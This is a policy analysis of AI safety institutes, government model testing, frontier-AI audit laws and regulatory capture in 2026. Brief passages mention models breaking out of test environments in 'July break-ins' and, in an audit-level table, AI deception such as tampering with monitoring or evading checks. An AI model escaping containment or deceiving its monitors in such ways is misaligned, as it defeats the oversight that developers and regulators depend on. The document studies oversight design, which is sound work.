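The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the voluntary AI testing framework. It had not disclosed the document, the measures it would use or when companies would start, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

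Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, but keeping the procedure secret is harder to justify. Governments could safely publish which agency runs the tests, how long they take, which findings lead to a request for delay, and who makes that request. Without this information, a developer cannot tell whether officials are treating it the same as its rivals, and a foreign government cannot plan its own tests.

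### Does this amount to licensing?

Lawfare argued in October 2026 that the United States now has a de facto licensing system for AI models, regardless of the executive order's wording. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models is one piece of evidence for this, and another is that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. On this view, a company that has seen what happened to Fable 5 will seek approval before a launch even if no law requires it.

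The argument is easier to judge if we separate the usual features of a licence.

| Feature of a licence | American practice in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A company must ask permission first | No legal duty, but an invitation to share models up to 30 days before release |
| Officials can stop a company that goes ahead | Yes in Anthropic's case, through export controls |
| The conditions are public | No |
| Approval gives the company some security | Unclear, since no published rule limits later action |

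American practice resembles licensing mainly because officials can stop a company. The government forced only one developer to withdraw models, and it acted after the launch, in response to a specific report about the models' safeguards. A true licensing authority would have decided before the launch. OpenAI's decision to limit GPT-5.6 better supports Lawfare's argument, because the company changed a launch without a legal duty to do so. Similarly, Anthropic appears to have complied with the September request to keep models from the UK institute, although no published rule required it to.

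Lawfare's description of the pressure on companies is right, but "licensing" makes the American system sound more orderly than it is. Under a licensing system, a company can read the conditions in advance and challenge officials who apply them unfairly. The American system gives officials some of the same power to delay a model but gives companies little of that protection. It also gives the public less assurance than licensing would, because nobody outside the process knows whether a released model met any standard.

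The June episode also bears on the claim that companies share less with a body that can punish them. The US centre has no such power, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which does. After the department forced Anthropic's two best models off the market, the company promised the government earlier access and offered to have its staff work alongside the testers. Punishment led at least to promises of more sharing. This is only one case, and Anthropic may have offered more than it normally would because it badly wanted its products back. A company under threat may also hand over everything officials ask for but stop volunteering anything else. Still, the case makes it hard to argue that any link with enforcement will destroy cooperation.

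Britain would be wrong to expect the same result from similar powers. The United States has strong leverage over OpenAI and Anthropic because they are American companies. Britain's leverage comes mainly from its market, its computing resources and the quality of its testers. Good testers give companies a reason to cooperate voluntarily, and that reason would weaken if a new law made the institute worse at research.

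### The letter of 29 November

The UK institute's directors set out their view of the risks in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The letter is dated 29 November and became public the next day at Burnham's request. Its main conclusion, which Burnham read to MPs, was that if development continues as it is, AI might improve faster than the means of supervising and controlling it. The directors said they believed this but remained "highly uncertain".

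The directors also wrote in the letter that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", The Straits Times reported. They warned that people could lose control of AI, but did not say that this had already happened or was certain to happen.

Burnham responded with a plan for an international agreement. Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails for it:

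- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and offer its expertise to other countries. Burnham also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The government promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which requires essential services, data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

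None of this requires a developer to let the institute test a model, since Burnham has only asked companies to be transparent. The bill's reporting duties concern attacks on the organisations it covers and do not give officials a right to examine an unreleased model. The third guardrail depends on such a right, because independent experts cannot check how a developer manages its risks if the developer can refuse them access, as both governments saw in September.

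An international agreement is still a reasonable aim, since only American cooperation could have fully settled the dispute over Mythos 5.1. It may be hard to get, because Trump, according to Butcher, has argued that American developers should largely police themselves. It may also come late, because the G20 leaders do not meet under Britain's presidency until November 2027, and Burnham himself said the world could not wait that long. At METR's faster estimated rate, the length of tasks AI models can complete would grow about tenfold by then.

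Britain could meanwhile pass a short law requiring early access to models that companies intend to sell there. The law would not have covered Mythos 5.1, but it would cover most models that British people use and give Britain a rule to offer the G20 as a starting point.

### Who could block a model, and on what proof?

Members of the US Congress and outside groups have proposed several ways to give federal oversight a legal basis. The mildest is the bill to establish the US centre in law, which Roll Call attributes to Representative Jay Obernolte. It would make the centre a more secure technical partner without giving it power over developers.

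Also in June, a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. The bill would also stop states from making or enforcing laws on AI model development for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That could suspend important parts of California's SB 53 before anyone knew whether the federal requirements worked.

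A coalition of consumer and AI safety groups objected to this kind of exchange in a letter to the Senate, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published in September. The groups want the government to set binding safety standards, independent evaluators to test models, and states to keep the right to go further. They wrote that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". The dispute over Mythos 5.1 complicates this complaint, because in that case a government also helped decide how far transparency went.

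Representative Ted Lieu's bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). An executive department would make the decision, so the government could act within hours. But if the law defined an emergency too broadly, an administration could use it to threaten companies it disliked.

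Anthropic has suggested a much higher barrier to blocking a model. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that provision. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress.

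| | Lieu's bill | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Department of Homeland Security | A court, at the government's request |
| What would justify stopping a model | Certain emergencies | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Main advantage | Speed | Protection against political misuse |
| Main danger | An administration could misuse it | The government might never have enough proof |

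In June, the government would probably not have met the standard that Anthropic proposed four months later. The technique that led to Fable 5's withdrawal made the model identify software flaws, and Anthropic maintained that many weaker models could find the same ones. A judge would have had trouble calling that an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic's interest in the standard does not make the proposal wrong, since a court is a sensible protection against a secret or arbitrary decision. But legislators should know that the standard would probably have prevented the only forced withdrawal so far.

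The burden of proof may matter more than who decides. The UK institute's letter, used as evidence, would lead to a release under Anthropic's draft and a ban under ControlAI's plan. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to prove danger, and a witness who was "highly uncertain" would not be enough. Under ControlAI's plan, a developer would have to make a robust case that its model was safe, and it would struggle because the institute found no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques will work on much stronger systems.

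A law could avoid this by requiring less proof for a short delay than for a long one. For example, an official outside the institute could pause a release for 14 days if the institute had reasonable grounds to think that a serious danger needed more testing. To extend the pause, the official would have to convince a court, which would require stronger proof for each extension. The institute would present the evidence, and the official or the court would decide.

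A pause would still be expensive for the company, especially if a rival launched in the meantime. But Anthropic survived 19 days without its two best models, and in June the UK institute needed more time with Fable 5's safeguards, not a permanent ban. To discourage careless or political use, the law could require the official to publish the reasons afterwards, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. A British official could delay a launch in Britain but not in the United States.

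## Could private auditors supervised by government keep pace?

Institutes and regulators need skilled staff to examine each new model, and most have too few. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic propose that private organisations do much of this work, competing for customers under government supervision. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) introduced these "regulatory markets", and *Regulatory Markets* (2023) developed the idea.

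### How a regulatory market would work

Hadfield and Clark argue that governments are slow to turn an aim such as safety into technical requirements, and that companies and standards organisations have more technical knowledge but weren't elected to decide how much risk the public should accept. They propose a regulatory market, in which government would choose the outcome and private regulators would work out how to achieve it.

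One of their examples is stopping people from using frontier models to make biological weapons. It would work in four steps:

1. The government sets the outcome. It might require "high confidence" that a model can resist the best known methods of extracting help with dangerous toxins.
2. A group of experts assesses organisations that want to test models, and the government licenses several of them.
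3. By a fixed date, every developer must hire a licensed organisation. Developers can compare prices and efficiency, and can switch later.
4. The government keeps checking the licensed organisations' results. It can add conditions to a licence, suspend it or withdraw it.

The government could authorise these private regulators to set requirements for their clients and collect fines, which would give them more power than an ordinary auditor.

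Hadfield and Clark expect this system to adapt faster than an agency because auditors could change their methods without a new law. A firm that invented a better way to find jailbreaks could start using it with its next client. The prospect of profit would attract investors, and engineers who know the latest models could leave AI developers and start their own auditing firms. Several firms could also try different methods at the same time. Hadfield and Clark doubt that a public agency could do the same, because governments are not set up to take the financial risks of inventing new technology.

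The same private regulator could work in several countries. In an example about facial recognition, Canada, Japan and the United Arab Emirates each choose which of seven private regulators to license. A company that satisfies one regulator can then sell in every country that has licensed that regulator, and each country still sets its own targets.

The design is most convincing when officials can count the outcome. If self-driving cars under one private regulator crash more often than those under others, accident records will show it. But officials can't judge companies that test AI for bioweapons risks by counting attacks, because even one attack could be a disaster and several years without one prove little. The expert group would have to judge the testers' methods instead and keep revising its view of what "high confidence" requires, and any delay in that work would slow the whole market.

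An AI safety institute would be a good place for that group. It could publish basic test methods, assess applicants for licences and repeat some of their audits. It could also give every applicant the same model, with weaknesses that the institute had found and kept secret, and see who discovered them. For this work, the institute would have to keep testing frontier models itself, because otherwise it could not tell a good audit from a poor one. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still need their own experts and reliable funding.

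Hadfield and Clark also argue that supervising five or ten private regulators is easier than supervising 1,000 companies. This advantage is much smaller for frontier AI, which has only a handful of leading developers. They also warn that competition may fail where only two or three companies make a type of AI. Even with six developers and three private regulators, each regulator would have two clients on average, and losing one could cost it half its income.

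### California's voluntary auditors

California has adopted part of the idea in SB 813, though the bill changed a great deal. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an early version in which the attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models, and developers would have civil immunity if a certified model caused harm. In a later version, a new state commission would choose the private bodies, according to a California Legislature analysis.

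The governor signed a much milder law on 9 September 2026, without the immunity or the commission. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organisations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. It must also develop procedures for suspending them, for example over conflicts of interest or false statements. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

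SB 813 lacks two of the main parts of a regulatory market. Developers do not have to hire one of these organisations, and the state approves auditors but does not set an outcome for AI models to meet. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, a court can consider that the system passed an audit, but the audit does not decide the case.

Legislators were right to drop the immunity. It would have made a certificate so valuable that developers would have had a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. But without immunity or a requirement, developers may see little reason to pay for an audit. Demand would have to come from customers, insurers or other laws, such as the one in Illinois.

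### Illinois's compulsory audits

Illinois's SB 315 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028. California's and New York's frontier AI laws have no such requirement, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). Illinois passed the law although the Trump administration strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

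The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have experience with experts in frontier model safety. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must provide all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It can require auditors to read this material on its premises and take no copies.

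The auditor then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any important failures and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state. The developer can remove trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security. The act entitles state officials only to a redacted copy, which will make it harder for them to judge the auditor's work.

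The audit also checks only whether a developer has obeyed the act's rules on safety frameworks and transparency, including the duty to follow its own framework. A developer with a weak framework could follow it and pass. In a regulatory market, the government would decide what counts as safe enough, but in Illinois the developer writes most of the standard that the auditor applies.

### The White House accord

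The White House arranged for outside audits sooner than either state. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (listed as SpaceX in the later commitments) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team checks those controls, and an outside auditor assesses whether they work. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all three layers and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements.

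On 3 December the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by that date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

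If the companies meet the first deadline, they will have hired auditors about three months after signing the accord, whereas Illinois allowed about 18 months between passing its law and requiring audits. But the accord's auditors will start work up to a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first they may have no agreed standard to apply.

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the published commitments set no deadline for the auditors. The commitments also do not specify who will check the auditors. The task force could do this, but it has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It could ask the US centre to review the auditors' methods, though the centre would need more money and staff to do that well.

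| | Regulatory market | California, SB 813 | Illinois, SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers hire an auditor? | Yes | No | Yes, from 2028 | They have promised to by 31 December 2026 |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer, if it wants one | The developer, within legal limits | The developer |
| What does the auditor check? | Whether the model meets the government's outcome | Risks, and controls that state law requires | Compliance with the act and the developer's own framework | Whether the company's internal controls work |

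### What an auditor has to see

The word "audit" can describe anything from a few weeks of testing to permanent inspection of a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves. Each level adds to the access required at the level below.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could still miss |
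|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model, its written reasoning, the model with some safeguards off, a few internal documents | Differences between the company's documents and its practice; anything it hides |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Grey-box access to important systems, samples of training and test logs, computing records, safety cases, past incidents, staff from several teams | Problems outside the samples; skilled deception |
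| 3. High | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring, any decision or process the auditor wants to examine | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, computer hardware, facilities at short notice, with several independent teams | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they judged that levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. Level 4 is meant for cases such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

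The July break-ins show why the audit level matters. A level 1 auditor studies one system and mostly accepts what the company says about everything else, so it could easily miss a badly secured test environment. A level 2 auditor would see records of earlier incidents and could ask engineers how they contain their agents. Illinois's access rules might support a level 2 review of documents, but the act doesn't explicitly require auditors to test a model. Level 2 would also suit the White House accord, under which auditors assess whether a company's controls work.

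Brundage and colleagues' very rough estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit at level 1, $1 million or more at level 2, and several million dollars a year above that. A $1 million audit would cost the smallest company covered by Illinois's law about 0.2% of its annual revenue, so money is not a good reason to stop at level 1. Finding enough auditors may be harder. Only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI in early 2026, including those at government institutes. (Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that could carry out such audits and would benefit from more demand.)

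Like safety cases, audits go out of date when a system changes. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire automatically when an important assumption stops being true. An annual audit, as in Illinois, could work for matters that change slowly, such as who has the authority to stop a release, but claims about what a model can do need a new check at each major release.

### When the laxer auditor wins

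Competition could also make audits worse. Suppose a developer is choosing between two licensed auditors that charge the same fee, and a serious finding would delay its next model by a month and cost it $20 million. The strict auditor reports a serious finding in 40% of its audits and the lenient one in 10%, so choosing the lenient auditor would reduce the developer's expected cost from delays from $8 million to $2 million.

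| | Strict auditor | Lenient auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Average cost of delay | 40% × $20 million = $8 million | 10% × $20 million = $2 million |
| Total expected cost to the developer | $8.5 million | $2.5 million |

The developer saves $6 million on average by choosing the lenient auditor. Even if the strict auditor charged nothing, hiring it would still cost the developer $5.5 million more. The strict auditor will probably have to become more lenient or lose most of its clients.

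Even if everyone in this example is honest, two auditors could easily disagree about what "high confidence" means, and developers would tend to hire the one with the more generous view. California and Illinois both forbid fees that depend on the result, but a developer can still pay a strict auditor in full and then hire somebody else the following year.

Hadfield and Clark argue that private regulators should compete on price and efficiency, not on how well they protect the public, because any that fell below the government's standard would lose their licences. This works only if the government notices when one does. As a warning, they cite the credit rating agencies of the 2008 financial crisis, which had no formal government oversight and which the law protected from liability for their errors. They also cite Boeing, whose regulator had too little money to supervise the company's certification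 work.

Some developers might prefer a strict auditor because customers such as hospitals or banks would trust the result more. That would help if customers could tell strict auditors from lenient ones, but most cannot.

### Assigned auditors

The most direct solution is to stop developers from choosing their auditors. A public body could assign auditors from a licensed list, and developers could pay fixed fees into a common fund. The lenient auditor in the example would then gain no business from being lenient. Developers could still object to an auditor with a conflict of interest, such as a large contract with a rival.

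Assigning auditors to companies would remove some of the competition that is supposed to make private regulators inventive, because auditors who are guaranteed work have less reason to develop better tests. The public body could restore some of that incentive by giving more audits to firms that find more of the weaknesses the institute has hidden. Auditors would then compete to satisfy a body that wants problems found, not companies that would rather avoid them.

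Brundage and colleagues also discuss having insurers pay auditors, since insurers lose money if an auditor misses a dangerous fault. This may not fully work for the worst risks, because insurers can limit their cover or exclude AI altogether. Brundage and colleagues do not yet recommend a particular payment system, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. But at level 3 they would require somebody other than the developer to pay, which neither California nor Illinois requires.

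### Liability

Courts could make careless auditors pay for the harm they failed to prevent. Suppose a lenient audit adds a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that would cause $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 million, and being liable for it would make most audit firms more careful.

However, a small firm with $5 million in assets cannot pay $1 billion. It would go bankrupt after losing $5 million, so its own expected loss is only $5,000. Requiring $100 million of insurance would raise the expected payout to about $100,000, still a tenth of the expected damage, and would give the insurer a reason to examine the firm's methods before setting a price. Victims would also have to prove that a better audit would have prevented the harm, which could take years. Liability is therefore more useful against ordinary, fairly frequent failures than against catastrophes.

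### Public scores

An institute could publish how many hidden weaknesses each auditor found, and which audited models later had serious incidents. Customers and insurers could then judge which auditors' approval to trust. Brundage and colleagues similarly want companies, charities and insurers to fund public assessments of auditors' quality.

Scores based on a few tests would be unreliable, though. If one auditor finds 80% of weaknesses in the long run and another finds 60%, and the institute tests each on ten, the worse auditor will equal or beat the better one about 22% of the time. Serious incidents are even rarer than tests, so the institute would learn little about an auditor from them for years. The institute would need to use many hidden weaknesses and replace them often, because auditors would learn to look for the old ones.

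### Spot checks by the institute

An institute could also repeat a random sample of audits, using tests that the auditors have not seen. Suppose it rechecks one audit in four and recognises excessive leniency half the time. It would catch only one lenient audit in eight, but if a firm was lenient in all eight of its audits in a year, the institute would have about a 66% chance of catching it at least once. Occasional checks can therefore discourage habitual leniency, provided that losing its licence would cost a firm more than it gains from the extra clients.

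These checks would be expensive for a small institute. If developers released 40 frontier models a year and each recheck cost as much as a level 1 audit, rechecking a quarter of the models would cost $3 million to $6 million a year. That is 30% to 60% of the US centre's $10 million budget, though the UK institute could afford it. The institute would also need access to the version of the model that the auditor tested, which the law requiring the audit should guarantee.

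Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of America's listed companies. The non-profit would need government approval for its standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. An institute could give the non-profit evidence from spot checks and leave the penalties to it.

A supervisor may hesitate to withdraw an auditor's licence if there are only three auditors, because the other two might not have enough staff to take on the extra clients. Developers could then miss their legal deadlines through no fault of their own. The supervisor could more easily use smaller penalties, such as barring a lenient auditor from taking new clients for six months or making it pay for another firm to repeat its work.

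## How can an institute stay close to companies and remain independent?

Developers have some influence over whether an institute keeps its access to models, its best researchers and its political support. The risk of losing these can give the institute a reason to be lenient, as an auditor has with clients who can dismiss it. Araujo and colleagues noted in 2024 that critics already worried that the institutes' productive relationship with industry might affect their impartiality.

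Capture occurs when a public body stops serving the public and starts serving those it should check. It does not require bribery or even bad intentions. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) sets two conditions for it: a policy outcome goes against the public interest, and industry influence caused it. Suppose an institute drops a test after a developer complains. The institute was right to listen if the developer showed that the test was faulty, but this is capture if the institute wanted to avoid an argument before the next model arrived. Outsiders would see the same thing in both cases, so capture is hard to prove.

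### How an institute could lose its independence

The hardest problem for an institute to avoid is depending on companies for information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, argues that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Officials who recognise that they lack knowledge ask experts, who often work for the companies. Frontier AI fits this description closely. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, and the institute had no way to compel access. An institute in that position might soften its report on one model to secure access to the next.

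A shared outlook is harder to notice, and it can develop without any company doing anything. Many of an institute's researchers trained alongside the people whose models they test, and some used to work with them. They may come to think a model has done well if experts need two days to jailbreak it, because everyone they know thinks so, but a hospital that relies on the model might disagree.

Companies can also influence an institute in more familiar ways, through staff moves, funding and lobbying. A researcher who hopes to join a developer next year may avoid offending it. A company that helps fund a research programme may influence which questions researchers study. Lobbyists can persuade ministers to give an institute a narrower job, and its staff will then study the wrong subjects, even if they do so honestly.

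### What the evidence on AI companies shows

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews about American AI policy in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with experts at European and British organisations. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed the experts a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

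| Kind of influence | Interviews (out of 17) | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies' voluntary commitments become the starting point for regulation |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Influence over academics | 10 | University researchers need companies' money and computing power |
| Managing information | 9 | Companies withhold details of their training data |
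| Status | 7 | Officials defer to well-known executives and engineers |
| Influence over the media | 7 | Companies pay for articles and co-host events |

These counts measure which kinds of influence worried the experts, not how often each one succeeds. The sample was small and not random, and some experts may have chosen items they would not have thought of without the list. Most did not believe companies had already captured American AI policy. They mainly feared weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed the older idea of capture, in which large companies seek strict rules to keep out smaller rivals.

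A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they know more than anyone else. This especially matters for AI safety institutes because they spend most of their time on such details. An institute's staff could have a long, well-informed argument with a developer about whether a classifier blocks 97% or 99% of attacks without ever asking whether the model should be on sale.

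The newest evidence is broader but no more conclusive. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, 75 of which came from Reuters. The most common categories were attempts to shape public debate and ways of avoiding or breaking existing laws. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation.

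Birhane and colleagues call the situation an emergency, but they say their study does not measure how much capture occurs. They also define capture more loosely than Wei and colleagues do. If a company breaks a privacy law and an independent regulator fines it the following year, that would not be capture under Wei and colleagues' definition. News articles also over-represent conflict, since few journalists report that an official listened to a lobbyist and then ignored the advice.

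Neither study examined an AI safety institute from the inside. Two older industries have much longer records of what happens when inspectors work closely with companies.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its work, because it cannot hire enough engineers to check every part of an airliner. By the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees belonged to a unit that checked designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. An FAA office of about 45 people supervised them.

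The 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor at a time and could push the aircraft's nose down. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings set off MCAS repeatedly on two flights. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

During development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the tail each time it activated, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. Important FAA staff did not know this. An international panel of aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The information was spread across many documents, and nobody at the agency had all of it.

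The US House transportation committee's final report on the Boeing 737 MAX (2020) describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly. The pilot considered the result catastrophic. Four Boeing employees with authority to act for the FAA learned of this and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents with such authority said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

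The committee also criticised FAA managers for sometimes overruling their own technical experts in Boeing's favour. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the 737 MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The agency let airlines keep flying the plane while Boeing worked on a repair.

Several of these failures could easily happen in AI. A developer can change a model or its safeguards after the main test, as Boeing changed MCAS, and the institute may not learn of it. The people who know about a weakness often work for the developer and may fear losing their jobs if they report it. An overworked institute might also start accepting developers' own test results for subjects that seem routine, as MCAS did at first.

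The comparison with aviation has limits, because the institutes have not handed their testing to developers. The UK institute's own researchers attacked the safeguards on GPT-5 and Fable 5, whereas the FAA left much of the checking to Boeing. Illinois's audits are closer to the FAA's arrangement, since the developer pays the auditor. Aviation regulators have also spent decades agreeing on methods for judging whether a part is safe, and AI testers have very few such methods.

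The 737 MAX case suggests that legal powers would not be enough to make an institute independent. The FAA could have refused to certify the aircraft or grounded it after the first crash. It had far more power than the UK institute has ever had, but it still relied on Boeing's account of the most important system.

Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that requires the FAA to approve the people who act on its behalf, and penalises managers who interfere with their work. The law also requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including changes to systems like MCAS. An institute's testing agreements could similarly require a named engineer at the developer to confirm what has changed since the main test.

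### Peer inspection in nuclear power

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Before the end of the year, American nuclear companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that inspects all of the country's commercial nuclear plants. Roughly every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other plants visits each site and watches people work, looking for bad habits as well as broken rules.

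INPO then gives the plant a rating from 1 to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public, but at a private annual meeting chief executives learn how their plants compare. A bad rating is embarrassing, and it can also raise a plant's insurance premiums, because the industry's jointly owned insurer considers INPO's ratings when setting them.

Joseph Rees called his study of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Each company therefore has a reason to want the others inspected properly. Confidentiality makes workers more willing to admit mistakes. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer in the decades after INPO began, but it's hard to say how much INPO contributed, since the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules over the same period.

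Peer pressure did not always work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a severe assessment of the company's management, and its top executives left in 1988. INPO's private criticism had much more effect once the regulator had closed the plant.

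INPO and the NRC can also miss the same problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The corrosion had been developing for years.

Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, and they share a reputation. After the July break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, European officials asked other leading developers about their security too. A developer with good containment therefore has some reason to care whether its rivals' containment works.

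But Google seems very unlikely to send engineers to spend two weeks inside OpenAI. Nuclear plants in Ohio and Georgia mostly did not compete for customers when INPO began, and they used similar equipment that changed slowly. AI developers compete for the same customers with methods they keep secret. They have no jointly owned insurer that can raise their premiums, and neither the United States nor Britain has an equivalent of the NRC that can order a shutdown on safety grounds under published rules. The Frontier Model Forum shares research and advice but does not run INPO-style inspections.

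An institute could solve part of this problem by doing the inspections itself. Its researchers don't compete with the companies they visit, and they could compare containment at several developers without passing on anyone's secrets. The institute could give each developer's board a confidential rating and say how many other companies did better. Because of what happened at Peach Bottom, it should also be able to send a very poor rating to someone with the power to act on it. In the EU that would be the Commission. Nobody in Britain has that power yet, so Parliament would have to grant it first.

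### Political control

Governments as well as companies can threaten an institute's independence. A government can control what the institute examines, who runs it and what it publishes. This danger is separate from capture by industry because politicians may want to hurt a company as well as help one.

The US centre had a difficult 2026 in this respect. Its new director, the AI researcher Collin Burns, lost the job in April after four days. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman's letter to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, says many people believed the reason was the administration's hostility towards Burns's former employer. If they were right, this was political interference against a company. At about the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national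 cyber director.

In June, officials told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration carried out President Trump's executive order on testing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Within weeks, Republican senator Ted Budd objected in a letter to Kratsios and Cairncross that asked about the reported instruction (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The letter argued that the centre's research helps American companies that build models and tests, and that the government should publish as much of it as possible. In August, Khanna's letter asked why the centre had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

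The pause was supposed to last while officials implemented the order. The White House said in August that it had finalised the testing framework, but by November the centre had still not resumed its reports on what it finds when it tests models. It has continued to publish other work, including advice on how to test models and October's guidance on AI incidents.

The Commerce Department also removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy, according to *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (Wang, 2026). The change followed a dispute about population statistics and apparently had nothing to do with AI. But the centre belongs to the same department, so its staff may have lost a rule they could have cited if asked to change a result.

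In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026, citing The Information). A White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

On 8 November, ABC News published an Associated Press story in which two anonymous former officials said the centre was reporting informally to the White House. At the time, the centre still had no permanent leader and was not publishing its research. Critics told the news agency that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others said that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

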